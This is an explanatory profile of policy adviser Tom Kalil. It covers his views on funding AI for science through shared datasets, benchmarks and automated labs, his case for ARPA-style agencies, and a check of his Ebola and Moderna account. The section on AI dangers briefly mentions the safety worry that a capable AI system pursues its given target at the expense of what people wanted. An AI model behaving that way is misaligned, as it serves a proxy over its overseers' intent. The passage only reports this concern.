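# Tom Kalil's views on AI for science and ARPA-style research agencies

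## Who Tom Kalil is and where he has set out his views

Tom Kalil is an American adviser on science and technology policy. He spent sixteen years in the White House, under Presidents Clinton and Obama, and since May 2024 he has run Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs research programs and looks for donors to fund them. He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up science most where funders pay for shared datasets, clear tests of progress and automated laboratories. He also argues that agencies modeled on DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, take risks that ordinary research funders refuse.

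Academic scientists in the United States rely mostly on grants. A researcher writes a proposal, other specialists in the field review it, and an agency such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) or the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds the proposals judged best. Kalil told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government*, that reviewers are there to judge what can't be measured, such as whether a researcher is asking an interesting question. An ARPA-style agency, a public research funder modelled on DARPA, instead gives the choice to a program manager, an expert on a short term who designs a program around one ambitious goal, picks the teams and can end their funding. The programs typically run for three to five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation. Idea Machines' *DARPA and Advanced Manufacturing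 with William Bonvillian* contrasts NSF managers, who mainly supervise selection by committee and issue the grants, with DARPA managers, for whom choosing the winners is only the start of the job. Short terms alone don't account for the difference, because by Kalil's account professors on loan from their universities also lead much of NSF, including a computer science division with a budget of a billion dollars.

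### Career

Kalil, who is not a scientist, studied political science and international economics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He traces his whole career to deciding to volunteer for Michael Dukakis's presidential campaign in the summer of 1987. Early on he also worked for a firm that represented the semiconductor industry, where he was the principal staffer to Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who chaired the technology committee of the industry's trade association. Moore had written in 1965 about how fast chips would improve, and the industry later drew up a common roadmap of the advances needed to keep that pace. In Hear This Idea's *Tom Kalil on Institutions for Innovation (with Matt Clancy)*, a December 2024 podcast interview, Kalil called this a "positive self fulfilling prophecy", meaning a stated goal that comes true partly because people organise themselves around it. He also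 uses the phrase to describe several of his later projects.

Friends from the Dukakis campaign brought Kalil to Little Rock in 1992 to write position papers for Bill Clinton. After the election he joined the National Economic Council, a new White House office that coordinated economic policy, where he was responsible for technology. In 1993 he saw an early web browser running on DARPA's internet connection, which was at least 100 times faster than a dial-up modem, and he told people around the White House what was coming. By his account, this made them more willing to listen a few years later, when he wanted money for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of a few billionths of a metre.

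The scientists Kalil consulted on nanotechnology talked about contrast agents and gigapascals. He restated their ideas as finding tumours before they were visible to the eye, storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and making materials stronger than steel at a fraction of the weight. Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and by Kalil's figure, federal spending on it had reached $23 billion by 2019. Kalil sees his contribution as translating between two groups who do not normally talk to each other, and he relies on a network of specialists to tell him whether an idea is sound. As an example of a failure, he told Wiblin and Harris that the government put money into flat-panel displays when Japan and Korea already dominated the market, and he doubts that much came of it.

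During the Bush years Kalil worked for the chancellor of the University of California, Berkeley, where he helped set up research programs that crossed departments. He returned to the White House in 2009 and spent all eight years of the Obama administration at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, with a team of about twenty. His projects there included the BRAIN Initiative, a program to build better tools for neuroscience, and a law that lets every federal agency offer prizes of up to $50 million. He then became chief innovation officer of Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The Schmidts also gave the founding donation for Kalil's present organisation, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Former Clinton and Obama Science Staffer Launches New Philanthropic Organization* (2024).

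### Ties that bear on his views

Kalil helps run several of the things he recommends. He chairs Convergent Research, which launches focused research organizations, nonprofits with a chief executive and a fixed lifetime that each build one tool or dataset a field needs. He sits on the board of FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI agents for science, according to Foresight Institute's *Tom Kalil*. Renaissance Philanthropy raises money for the kinds of program he argues for. It is also working with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on a $30 million AI for science challenge that Google's charitable arm funds, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Rethinking AI for Science Funding*. It works with ARIA, the British ARPA-style agency, partly to attract private and philanthropic money to ARIA's programs.

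Kalil is open about these ties, and they don't make his arguments wrong. When Hear This Idea asked him what should replace the center grant, a large grant shared among many investigators, he began by saying that he chairs Convergent Research, and he added that its model is not right for most projects. But he is a promoter as well as a commentator, so his praise for focused research organizations or for ARIA is stronger evidence when someone without those ties agrees.

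He has also influenced what others write about his subject. Statecraft, a newsletter that interviews officials about how they got things done, began with a suggestion from Kalil in 2023, according to its editor in *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*. That same year, Kalil urged the writer Eric Gilliam to produce histories of ARPA projects, arguing that people starting new agencies would want to read them, as Gilliam recounts in *An Oral History Interview with ARIA*. Gilliam's histories may be perfectly good, but they are not quite independent of Kalil's enthusiasm, which matters to a reader using them to check it.

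### Interviews and articles

Kalil has explained his views mostly in conversation. The fullest source on his career is his April 2019 interview with Wiblin and Harris for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social benefit. Most of the interview is about how to get things done in government, but it also includes his comparison of DARPA with NSF, his case for prizes, and a long exchange about threats to human survival.

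Kalil's main text on AI is the Federation of American Scientists' *AI for science*, a short question-and-answer article published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. He starts from AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that had just predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins, and discusses how science agencies and researchers could use machine learning to speed up discovery. In the same year he wrote up one of his thought experiments for policymakers. He also interviewed the engineer Erika DeBenedictis, about automating work on proteins, and Martin Borch Jensen, who co-founded a biotech company that works on the diseases of ageing. The Federation's page of his articles, *Tom Kalil*, also lists a July 2024 piece on how to make an idea ready for policymakers.

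The later interviews overlap a good deal. In Clearer Thinking's *Becoming a policy entrepreneur (with Tom Kalil)* (2023), he describes a president's tools (legislation, the budget, executive action, the power to convene people, and recruitment) and explains how a government can create a market for a product that nobody yet makes. His December 2024 conversation with Hear This Idea covers the most topics: prizes, the faults of center grants, short-term government service, the habits of rich donors and, towards the end, AI for science. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, asked many of the questions. In HKS Student Policy Review's *From Moonshots to Stagnation*, a 2025 article in a Harvard Kennedy School student journal, Kalil defines a moonshot and defends the ARPA-style agencies against the idea that government no longer leads in innovation. He also gave a related talk in 2024,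 available as Foresight Institute Radio's *Agenda Setting is Underrated*.

His own words from 2026 are brief. In February he contributed one sentence to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Unlocking the AI for Science Revolution* (2026), a press release that calls for laboratory instruments designed for robots to operate. He said such instruments will speed up progress on compact fusion reactors, 600-mile-an-hour trains, new therapies and "materials that are stronger than steel and a fraction of the weight". He had used the last example to promote nanotechnology a quarter of a century earlier. The release also invites donors to support a fund for new instruments, so his sentence is a fundraising endorsement, and it contains no evidence for the forecast. The argument about instruments comes from a paper whose lead author is Kalil's colleague Charles Yang.

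In the middle of the year Kalil interviewed Dorothy Chou of Google DeepMind for Renaissance Philanthropy's *Funding the Future of Science*. The claims about why AlphaFold worked and who should fund what are Chou's, but Kalil's questions show what he worries about. He points out that researchers began contributing to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive AlphaFold depended on, in 1971, and asks what it would take to repeat that success elsewhere. He also doubts that funders with different incentives will coordinate unless someone makes them.

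Other recent material comes from Kalil's colleagues or his organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy. *The ARPA for Philanthropy* (Williams, 2026), published in May, is an interview with Kumar Garg, who founded the organisation with Kalil. Renaissance Philanthropy has also been interviewing and surveying scientists, including sceptics, about where AI helps and where it does not. It planned to publish the results in late 2026 and use them to advise large funders, according to its *Charting AI’s Role in Scientific Discovery*.

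### Influence without authority

Kalil calls his way of working "influence without authority". In the Clinton White House he had a desk, a telephone and a business card, but no budget and hardly any staff, so he could get things done only by persuading people who did not report to him. Visitors would tell him that their field was important. He would agree for the sake of argument and ask what they wanted him to do, and a surprising number could say only that he should make it a priority. So he asked them to imagine being in the Oval Office with a president who offers to call anyone on the planet on behalf of their idea. The president can give orders to the head of a federal agency and can challenge the head of a company or a university. Whom should the president call, and what should the president ask them to do? Kalil put this question to his interviewers in 2019, 2023 and 2024, changing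 only the cause. He told Clearer Thinking that an answer leads to more questions: why the people called would want to help, who would be the best person to make the request, and how to make it easy for them to agree.

He applies the method at every level. Some Berkeley students had written to the chancellor about the university's patents and the price of medicines in poor countries. When they had heard nothing after a month, Kalil told them to draft the reply they hoped to get and send it to the person who would edit it. His advice on DARPA is similar. He told Wiblin and Harris that an outsider who wants DARPA to take up a problem should find a first-rate scientist with a good plan who is willing to work there for four years, rather than lobby for the problem.

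This explains why he tends to judge a proposal by whether it specifies who should do what. That is a good filter for someone short of time, but it counts against important problems that nobody yet knows how to tackle. Wiblin made roughly this point in 2019, saying he thought many things were very important without being sure what should be done about them. Kalil was not very sympathetic. It seemed to him that having nothing to propose after thinking hard about an issue weakened the case, at least for anyone trying to get a policymaker's attention.

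### What he has said about the dangers of AI

Kalil touched on the dangers of advanced AI in the 2019 interview, mostly while describing how researchers might persuade the government to fund their work. Wiblin had suggested that it was harder to get people to act on AI than on asteroids, because AI seemed less like a plain engineering problem. Kalil replied that if a critical mass of AI researchers said the government should double its spending on AI safety, and set out the research directions and the cost, their opinion could make a significant difference, provided that they had a champion inside government. They would not need a consensus. The example was hypothetical, and Kalil did not say that spending should double.

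He came closer to giving his own view when he discussed metrics. He said that Britain's National Health Service once judged people on whether they cut waiting times, and that patients were driven around in ambulances for longer as a result. He concluded that it can be bad to maximise any single objective and let it replace human judgment. AI safety researchers have a similar worry, that a capable system will pursue the target it was given at the expense of what people wanted. Kalil applied the lesson to algorithms already used to make decisions in 2019. His only comment on systems that might one day improve themselves over and over was that they would seem "more abstract to people", which is a remark about persuasion and doesn't show how likely he thinks such systems are. He also found it hard to imagine how training more people in both AI and policy could turn out badly.

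When asked about building a public movement around the long-term future, Kalil said he would start with problems that are both very likely and very harmful, and leave unlikely catastrophes until society had got better at dealing with the likely ones. He gave antibiotic resistance and Alzheimer's disease as examples of likely problems, and had earlier included climate change, but he did not say which group AI belonged to.

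In December 2024 Clancy asked Kalil how government, companies and philanthropy should divide the work on AI in general. Kalil answered about AI for science and did not mention risk there or elsewhere in the conversation, although he had earlier listed a DARPA contest to find and fix flaws in critical software with AI among the prizes he liked. He does not mention risk in the HKS Student Policy Review article or to Statecraft either. He does not estimate the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI or take a position on regulating the companies that build the most capable systems in any of these four interviews, including the one from 2019. These omissions don't show whether he is worried about AI risk.

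## What Kalil thinks AI needs in order to speed up science

Kalil's argument about AI begins with AlphaFold, which uses a protein's sequence of amino acids to predict the shape it folds into. That shape largely determines what the protein does, and working it out by experiment is slow and expensive. In his August 2022 article for the Federation of American Scientists, Kalil asked what had made AlphaFold's success possible and whether funders could create the same circumstances in other fields. His answer, which he called partial, was that researchers on protein structure had a large open database and a shared way of measuring progress.

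### AlphaFold and the common task method

The database was the Protein Data Bank, which contains the results of more than 200,000 experiments by thousands of researchers over 50 years, all in a standard format, according to another article from the Federation of American Scientists. The measure of progress came from CASP, a contest that began in 1994. Entrants predict the shapes of proteins whose structures other scientists have just worked out but not yet made public, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. In 2020 AlphaFold reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of an experiment, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common Task Method*, a guide for donors that reuses much of Kalil's 2022 text.

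The linguist Mark Liberman calls this way of organising research the common task method. Many teams work on one defined problem with shared data, an agreed score and a public ranking. Kalil lists four elements:

1. The task has a formal definition with a clear mathematical meaning.
2. Anyone can get high-quality data in a standard format that is ready to use.
3. One or more numerical scores decide what counts as success.
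4. A public leaderboard shows which methods are currently best.

Erika DeBenedictis, the engineer Kalil interviewed the same year, would add a fifth element, the ability to generate new data on demand. Teams that train on a fixed dataset for long enough end up fitting their models to its quirks (overfitting), and new data exposes the problem. Researchers can also use the model to choose the measurements that would improve it most, so they need fewer measurements. A field can also start with a small dataset and expand it over time.

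According to Kalil, Michael Frumkin, who founded Google's applied science group and now advises Renaissance Philanthropy, values the ability to produce data more than any finished dataset. Researchers may discover only after training a model that they chose the wrong thing for it to predict, and then they need to go back to the laboratory for different data.

Kalil also cites David Donoho, a Stanford professor who wrote that machine learning has succeeded essentially in the fields that applied the common task method systematically, such as automatic translation and voice recognition. This is decent evidence that the method helps, but Donoho started from the successes. Kalil gives no figure for how many fields set up a common task and made no progress, which a funder would also want to know.

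### Why so few fields have the data

Kalil thinks funders pay for too little of this work, partly because open datasets and benchmarks are public goods. They help a whole field, but the team that builds them often gains little more than anyone else. That team may also struggle to publish, because journals don't always consider a large dataset novel. No single researcher can decide how a community will measure progress, so someone has to get the rest to agree.

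A lot of data already exists in forms that outsiders can't use. Companies own many of the important datasets in chemistry, and they designed them before modern machine learning. Academics have to include a data management plan in their grant applications, but Kalil says nobody enforces the plans and researchers often share data in ways that are not useful. He said on Hear This Idea in 2024 that a federal agency was trying to change the incentives by devising an "s-index", which would give scientists credit for sharing data much as the h-index gives them credit for papers that others cite.

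According to Kalil, researchers also ask what dataset they could create with a grant of $500,000 to $1 million, rather than which dataset would transform their field regardless of cost, because they see no reliable way to get the latter funded. In 2024 he cited a survey from Fast Grants, a program that gave scientists money quickly during the pandemic. As he remembered it, 78% of the researchers said they would change their work a lot if they could spend the same amount of money however they liked. This suggests that existing grants shape what scientists propose, though the survey wasn't about datasets.

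The last obstacle is cost. Kalil cites an expert estimate that recreating the Protein Data Bank would cost $15 billion. That is about $75,000 for each of 200,000 experiments, and few other fields could hope to raise money on that scale. So he wants agencies to look for cheaper ways to take measurements, through automation, miniaturisation and running many experiments in parallel. As a precedent, he points to an NIH project that aimed to bring the cost of sequencing a human genome down to $1,000. He told Hear This Idea that the price had fallen from $100 million to nearly $100.

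The US government has taken up some of these ideas since 2022. Its AI plan calls for scientific datasets of "world-class" size and quality, the American Institute of Physics reported. NSF has a program for AI-ready datasets, according to Boston University's *Funding Opportunity NSF Launches the AI Enabled Scientific Discovery Program* (2026), and the Genesis Mission also includes specialised datasets, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The government also asked the public how to rewrite a separate national plan for AI research and published 333 responses, which are listed in NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*. Kalil's organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, posted its input on that plan on 13 June 2025, according to its *Insights*.

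### The case against center grants

Kalil thinks more money would not be enough if agencies distributed it in the usual way. US agencies usually fund projects too big for one laboratory through center grants, which often cover three universities and 20 principal investigators, the scientists who lead the laboratories. Kalil told Hear This Idea that each of the 20 "feels morally entitled to 5% of the budget" and then more or less pursues their own research, as long as it has some connection to the center's mission. He said you "absolutely could not" create a dataset like the Protein Data Bank this way.

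To illustrate the problem with an invented example, suppose a field needs 100,000 measurements of how materials behave, and a funder has $20 million. One organisation could spend $8 million on an automated production line that cuts the cost of each measurement to $100. It could spend another $2 million on staff who check the results and put them in one format. The remaining $10 million would buy all 100,000 measurements.

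If the funder gives the $20 million to a center instead, each of the 20 investigators expects $1 million, and none can afford the production line. They take the measurements by hand at, say, $500 each. Even if they spend every dollar on the shared dataset, they get 2,000 measurements each and 40,000 altogether, possibly in 20 different formats. They will probably get fewer, because each also has students to support and papers to write. A share of $1 million is also at the top of the range that Kalil says limits researchers' ideas.

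The example depends on automation making each measurement much cheaper and on nobody at the center being able to overrule the equal split. The case for a separate organisation is weaker where measurements are cheap to take by hand or where the center's director can withhold money. Kalil's 5% figure comes from his own observation, and he offers no study of how centers spend their grants.

His "absolutely" is too strong. The Protein Data Bank grew out of the work of thousands of scientists in separate laboratories, with no chief executive telling them which proteins to study. They did have a common format and careful curation. With those and several decades, separate laboratories can evidently build a great dataset. Kalil's argument is stronger when he says that a field needs someone in charge to build one quickly.

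That person could work at a university. Stanford HAI's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025) asks the government to support a new "team science" model of academic research for discoveries that use AI. To rule this out, Kalil would have to show that universities can't be made to work this way, which he hasn't tried to do.

### What he would fund instead

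For projects like the $20 million dataset, Kalil's main alternative is the focused research organization, the kind of single-purpose nonprofit that Convergent Research launches. Adam Marblestone, then at DeepMind, came up with the idea. Kalil helped him get a fellowship, and they spent a year asking more than 100 scientists and engineers whether this hypothetical kind of funding could remove an important bottleneck in their field. The Federation of American Scientists' *Supercharging Biomedical Science at the National Institutes of Health* proposes NIH grants of roughly $5 million to $15 million for such organizations.

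AlphaFold also gives some support to this part of the argument. In 2022 Kalil quoted a leading academic in protein structure prediction, who said that at DeepMind "everyone was rowing in the same direction". The AlphaFold work had 18 co-first authors, which the academic called completely foreign to universities, where first authorship matters a great deal for a career. But DeepMind is a company with a permanent staff and a rich owner. Its success shows the value of a united team, which is only one feature of a focused research organization.

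Kalil also wants to separate having an idea from carrying it out. A scientist may know which dataset a field needs but be unable to raise the money, persuade colleagues or get companies to release their data. He suggested that agencies give cash prizes for short papers describing the best datasets and common tasks, which other people could then build.

Renaissance Philanthropy has tried this at least twice. In 2025 it sponsored a contest at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, where winners shared $10,000 for two-page proposals, according to AI4Science Community's *Dataset Proposal Competition*. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Science Datasets* was a later call for proposals, run with the British science department, with a deadline in January 2026. It offered up to 25 first-round prizes of a few hundred pounds each and up to ten second-round prizes of £5,000, along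 with help finding collaborators and funders. The finalists' proposals have since been published, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Programs*. These contests collect ideas inexpensively, but £5,000 isn't enough to build a dataset, so the approach's success depends on whether somebody funds the winners.

Finally, Kalil would like to see networks of self-driving labs, in which software chooses an experiment, robots run it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. He would also like to see "cloud labs" whose equipment scientists can program remotely. He would start with urgent problems. By his figures, discovering and manufacturing a new material can take 17 to 20 years, which is too slow for climate goals set for 2050. A self-driving lab also supplies DeBenedictis's fifth element, since it can produce new data for a model on demand.

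Most laboratory instruments get in the way of this because manufacturers designed them for human hands, according to the February 2026 call from Renaissance Philanthropy. Governments and private investors committed nearly $2 billion to autonomous laboratories in 2025, yet researchers still have to improvise connections between robots and the equipment. Charles Yang and the other contributors want open data and instruments that software can control, robots can handle and laboratories can rearrange as modules. The supporters include university and national laboratory scientists, but also the head of Ginkgo Bioworks, which is developing such instruments. The diagnosis is still believable, because people who run automated labs make the same complaint.

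### Objections and replies

Kalil himself warned in 2022 that when a field organises itself around a score, researchers can become obsessed with getting the best one. They may stop treating other kinds of work as legitimate, compete when they should cooperate, and exaggerate their results with talk of "superhuman" performance. Some fields have had to create a separate conference track for "Wild and Crazy Ideas" because small improvements on a metric had crowded out other work.

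Kalil concedes all this and adds that the person who improves a dataset may get less recognition than the person who tops the leaderboard. This is a problem for his argument, because it means the common task method can worsen the shortage of people willing to build datasets. Separate conference tracks don't solve this, but prizes for dataset ideas and credit for sharing data might help more.

In the 2026 interview for Renaissance Philanthropy, Kalil asked Dorothy Chou of Google DeepMind how to answer people who see AlphaFold as "a once-in-a-generation stroke of luck". Chou replied that AlphaFold combined a well-defined problem with a clear measure of success, enough data to train and check the models, and a research culture in which people were comfortable with long projects and ignored the boundaries between disciplines. She thinks funders can create these conditions elsewhere. She is most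 hopeful about fields where the data exists but nobody has brought it together, such as genomics, climate modelling, materials discovery and parts of neuroscience.

Chou has inside knowledge of AlphaFold's history, but she also works for the company credited with it. Her first two conditions match Kalil's account, but they can't be sufficient, because the Protein Data Bank was already open when CASP began in 1994, and the 2020 result took another 26 years and better algorithms. Kalil was right to use the word "partial". A funder who supplies the data and the test improves a field's chances, but may still wait a long time for results.

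The Vesuvius Challenge, which began in 2023, is an encouraging example from outside biology. Its organisers deliberately created a dataset and a clear goal by releasing scans of a papyrus scroll that a volcano had carbonised in the year 79 and offering more than $1 million in prizes for reading it. Three entrants trained models that deciphered over 2,000 Greek letters, about 5% of the scroll. The approach worked quickly, though on a much narrower problem than protein structure.

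Some critics worry more about who benefits. In an essay for Renaissance Philanthropy, Chou and her colleague Zoë Brammer proposed that governments and philanthropists pay for versions of the Protein Data Bank for genomics, materials and climate. A reader commented that AlphaFold's economic gains had gone to Google rather than to the public archive that made it possible. AlphaFold's predictions are open to everyone, which partly answers this concern. Kalil had also suggested in 2022 that companies that would find a dataset useful might share the cost of collecting it or contribute their own data, including results from failed experiments. He didn't say what should happen if they decline and use the public data anyway.

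The hardest objection is that after a model proposes a drug or a battery material, somebody still has to make it and test it. Chou told Kalil that this can take experiments costing hundreds of thousands of dollars each. At $200,000 each, the $20 million in the earlier example would pay to check just 100 predictions. She also warned that an AI agent's mistake early in a project can affect the design of experiments and even clinical decisions.

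Chou proposes bringing in experimental scientists before the predictions are made and giving them money for testing that they don't have to justify in advance. She thinks universities and parts of the AI industry reward people for staying in simulation, where papers are easier to write and demonstrations look clean. She also wants a shared database of negative results that records the conditions under which experiments failed. The US AI plan similarly treats testing as the bottleneck. According to the American Institute of Physics, it directs the national laboratories to develop automated labs because predictions are of little use unless scientists can run more experiments.

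These replies fit what Kalil wrote in 2022 about experimental and computational teams working together. They also change the emphasis of his argument, because if testing is the bottleneck, a large archive of old measurements may help less than a laboratory that can take new ones.

### Mathematics and the laboratory sciences

Kalil wrote his article before general-purpose AI models could do much original science, and mathematics now provides a test of its argument. When Kevin Weil, a vice president at the AI company OpenAI, endorsed Renaissance Philanthropy's call for new instruments in February 2026, he said that AI was contributing solutions to open conjectures in mathematics and physics. Since then, general-purpose models have solved major open problems in mathematics. They can write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

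This supports Kalil's emphasis on clear tests, because a proof either passes the checker or fails, and nobody has to persuade a referee. The checker also gives mathematicians something like DeBenedictis's fifth element at very low cost, because a model can attempt any number of proofs and have each one checked.

The results give less support to his emphasis on datasets for particular fields. Models with broad training could use what mathematicians had already written, so nobody had to build a new Protein Data Bank for each open problem. But mathematics already had shared resources, including centuries of text and Mathlib, a public library of definitions and theorems in Lean that volunteers had spent years building. The results therefore suggest only that a field whose knowledge is already written down may not need a new dataset.

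Much of what chemists and biologists need to know has never been measured. No program can certify that a molecule is safe or that a new alloy won't crack. In his endorsement of the February 2026 call for new instruments, Michael Brenner, who works at Harvard and Google, said that automated research had made tremendous progress in coding and mathematics, and that the next frontier was to extend it to actual experiments.

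General models may still reduce the data that these sciences need. Chou told Kalil that models can now transfer knowledge between biology, chemistry and physics, whereas a few years ago each problem needed a lot of custom engineering. Kalil noted in 2022 that building prior knowledge into a model can sometimes reduce the data it needs. If Chou is right, some datasets that looked essential in 2022 will turn out to be larger than necessary, but scientists will still need to check predictions by experiment.

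A funder can test whether a new dataset would help before spending most of the money. The British call for datasets asked applicants to name a technical milestone to reach before receiving funding to scale up. For a dataset proposed today, a sensible milestone would be to collect a small sample, give it to the best general model, and see whether adding more data still improves the predictions.

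## Why Kalil favours ARPA-style agencies, and what critics say

ARPA-style agencies routinely run a small test before committing most of the money. Kalil told Hear This Idea in 2024 that he was already a fan of this model when Ebola broke out in West Africa in 2014, and that his experience of the outbreak made him a bigger fan.

### How a program starts and ends

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes the work of program managers at DARPA and at ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version. New managers come from universities, companies or other parts of government. They talk to researchers and industry, hold workshops and look for a gap nobody else is filling. Then they pitch a program to the agency's leaders, who accept it or ask for more work. At ARPA-E this process can take 18 months of a three-year contract, so each manager typically creates one program.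 A program might give ten teams $3 million each.

The pitch often includes a numerical target. In 2010 ARPA-E wanted new ways to store electricity for the grid and considered only ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, low enough to transform the industry. Companies later adopted that benchmark.

George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote a set of questions for vetting such proposals. Other ARPA-style agencies have adapted them, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. In paraphrase, they are:

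- What are you trying to do, in words without jargon?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of that approach?
- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will work?
- Who cares, and what difference would success make?
- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost, and how long will it take?
- What midterm and final tests would show that it is working?

Kalil doesn't mention these questions in the 2024 interview or in his 2025 defence of the ARPA-style agencies in HKS Student Policy Review, but his own tests overlap with them. He asks what has changed to bring a goal within reach, and says donors want to know how they would know if a project had succeeded.

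After the leaders approve a program, the manager chooses the teams. DARPA managers don't have to consult outside reviewers. ARPA-E managers collect reviews but can ignore the scores. More than half of the 22 proposals funded in one ARPA-E program had scores too low to win on ranking alone, as did about half of all the projects the agency funded between 2009 and 2015. Managers also put teams together. Robert Taylor, who ran DARPA's program for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, passed over the defence company Raytheon for a team he thought was a better cultural fit.

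The teams report every quarter, and the manager can revise their milestones, budgets and deadlines or cancel their projects. ARPA-E's managers expanded projects more often than they cut them, but a team that missed a major milestone was far more likely to lose its funding. Cancelling a project rarely ends the program. The manager usually moves the money to a stronger approach in the same program, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Internationale benchmark van gecoördineerde onderzoeksprogramma's* (2026), a comparison of six agencies for the Dutch government.

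### Tours of duty

Kalil's case rests largely on how these agencies hire. They rely on people who serve a "tour of duty". A DARPA program manager's badge shows the date they will leave, usually about four years after they start. Kalil contrasts these staff with political appointees like himself and civil servants who stay for 40 years, the two groups he says most people imagine working in government.

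In Kalil's view, short terms bring in a constant flow of new ideas. He also counts the resulting loss of institutional memory as an advantage, because DARPA may retry an idea that somebody at an ordinary agency would remember had failed in 1993. People on short terms are also more willing to take risks, and they are impatient, because waiting until next year would use up a quarter of their time in government. DARPA can also recruit top computer scientists from universities such as Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, who would serve for a few years but would not give up their careers.

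The ARPA-E figures offer some support for his claim about risk. Peer reviewers tend to mark down novel proposals, and the agency's managers chose projects that reviewers disagreed about more. This shows what managers do when they have discretion, but not that a short contract makes them bolder. Azoulay and colleagues suggested that agencies vary the length of managers' terms and study the effects, which would test Kalil's claim directly. They also warned that a manager may leave before a program's results are in, so its success or failure doesn't necessarily affect their next job.

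Forgetting past failures is the most doubtful of these advantages. After 11 years at ARPA-style agencies, Russell (2023) wrote in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* that people need to understand when and why the model fails. Kalil himself asks what has changed, but an agency that has forgotten what happened in 1993 can't tell whether the old obstacle is gone. His argument would be stronger if he said that an old failure shouldn't rule out another attempt.

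His last reason is that one manager can back an idea that other agencies oppose. Kalil calls this a "non-consensus" bet and illustrates it with a story about Ebola.

### Wattendorf, Ebola and Moderna

Before the outbreak, Kalil was briefed several times on DARPA's programs. Dan Wattendorf, a program manager there, told him it was unacceptable that a new infectious disease could spread for years before anyone had a treatment or a vaccine. Wattendorf wanted to cut the time "from bug to drug" to months. Kalil remembers saying this sounded good.

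Then Ebola struck, and President Obama prepared to ask Congress for emergency money. Kalil asked Wattendorf whether more funding would help, and Wattendorf and DARPA's leaders said yes. On a Friday afternoon, Kalil took the idea to the Office of Management and Budget, which puts together the president's spending requests. Officials there had already sent it to the other agencies, which all opposed it. The officials told Kalil they would include the funding in the request if he got every agency to agree by Monday. He and Wattendorf called the agencies, were referred to more technical staff, and eventually won them over.

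In 2024 Kalil named NIH and its infectious disease institute among the sceptics. The 2025 article lists NIH, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and BARDA, a federal office that develops medicines against biological threats and pandemics. It also says DARPA got the money despite their active opposition, and does not mention that Kalil and Wattendorf persuaded them.

Wattendorf also funded Moderna to work on infectious disease. The company was developing drugs from messenger RNA (mRNA), molecules that carry instructions for making a protein. Kalil says that without the program, Moderna would have worked on cancer because it is a more attractive market. He says the infectious disease work gave the country "a running start" when Covid arrived.

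Most of this fits the records, but Kalil's story combines two decisions made more than a year apart. DARPA started a program called ADEPT in 2011 (DARPA, 2024). Moderna received $0.7 million in March 2013 to begin work and showed that its mRNA could make animals produce useful amounts of antibodies, the proteins that fight infection. According to Xconomy's *Moderna Snags $25M DARPA Grant to Fight Pandemics With mRNA Drugs*, this persuaded DARPA to invest more. That October, it awarded the company up to $24.6 million over as long as five years (Moderna, 2013). The first reports of Ebola in West Africa came in March 2014, so the emergency request played no part in DARPA's decision to fund Moderna.

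That request, made in late 2014, totalled $6.18 billion, including $112 million for the Defense Department, all of which the Congressional Research Service listed under DARPA. According to the White House's *Emergency Funding Request to Enhance the U.S. Government’s Response to Ebola*, the money would pay for temporary protection using survivors' antibodies and for ways to develop vaccines in months instead of years, which was Wattendorf's goal. Congress provided the $112 million but directed only $45 million of it to DARPA, according to Office of Senator Durbin's *Defense Portion of FY15 Omnibus* (2014). Another $50 million went to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency for research expected to produce results sooner.

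In April 2015 DARPA announced a $45 million Ebola grant to a team led by Inovio, a biotech company working with DNA. It paid $21 million at first and the other $24 million in September, after the team had met its milestones (Inovio, 2015). A Vanderbilt University researcher on the team described the grant to VUMC News as an emergency commitment by the government. The matching sums suggest that Inovio's team received the emergency money, though perhaps not all of it. According to DARPA's *ADEPT*, the money supported several countermeasures, including an antibody that NIH scientists had discovered and that later improved survival in an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Neither account names Moderna as a recipient.

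Moderna's contract was also mainly for antibodies, which protect people quickly but temporarily. RNA vaccines were a separate part of the program, according to DARPA's *Autonomous Diagnostics to Enable Prevention and Treatment (ADEPT)*, although Moderna used some of the money to work on vaccines for Zika and chikungunya. DARPA paid for animal studies of an antibody against chikungunya. Moderna itself paid for the first human trial, with 22 healthy volunteers, and reported in 2019 that the treatment was safe and produced protective levels of antibody. Kalil's "running start" is a fair description because mRNA vaccines and mRNA antibodies both depend on getting mRNA into human cells safely.

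His claim about cancer is plausible but too definite. In 2013 Moderna planned to develop its own drugs for rare diseases and cancer first and to find partners for other conditions, and it called infectious disease a new area. An interviewee in Statecraft's *How to Build a Flying Ebola Hospital* recalled that neither industry nor government was asking for the kind of vaccines and antibodies that DARPA funded at Moderna. But partners could have taken the company into infectious disease later. AstraZeneca had already paid it $240 million upfront, nearly ten times what DARPA offered, to work on 40 possible drugs. DARPA probably got Moderna working on infectious disease sooner, but nobody can know whether the company would otherwise have stayed away from it until 2020.

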